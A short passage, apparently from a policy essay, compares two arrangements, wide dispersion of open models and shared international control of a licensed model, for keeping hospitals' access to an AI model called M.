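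But the hospitals need a right to keep using M, rather than a right to stop like the one these countries had. They also only rent access to M, while an airline owns its aircraft.

Two arrangements would give the hospitals something closer to ownership. Under wide dispersion, a hospital that has already tested an open model on its own machines can switch to it within hours without anyone's permission. The open model may be somewhat weaker, though, and if it misreads scans, the hospital may be the only party able to notice. Under shared control, Canada could keep a licensed copy of M and run it until the members voted to withdraw it. The hospitals could then keep using the stronger model, but if M proved dangerous and Canada ignored the vote, other countries could be harmed.

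Wide dispersion does best on speed, and hospitals could use it now, unlike shared control. Shared control is the best option for hospitals that need the strongest model and want their government to have a vote on its future.
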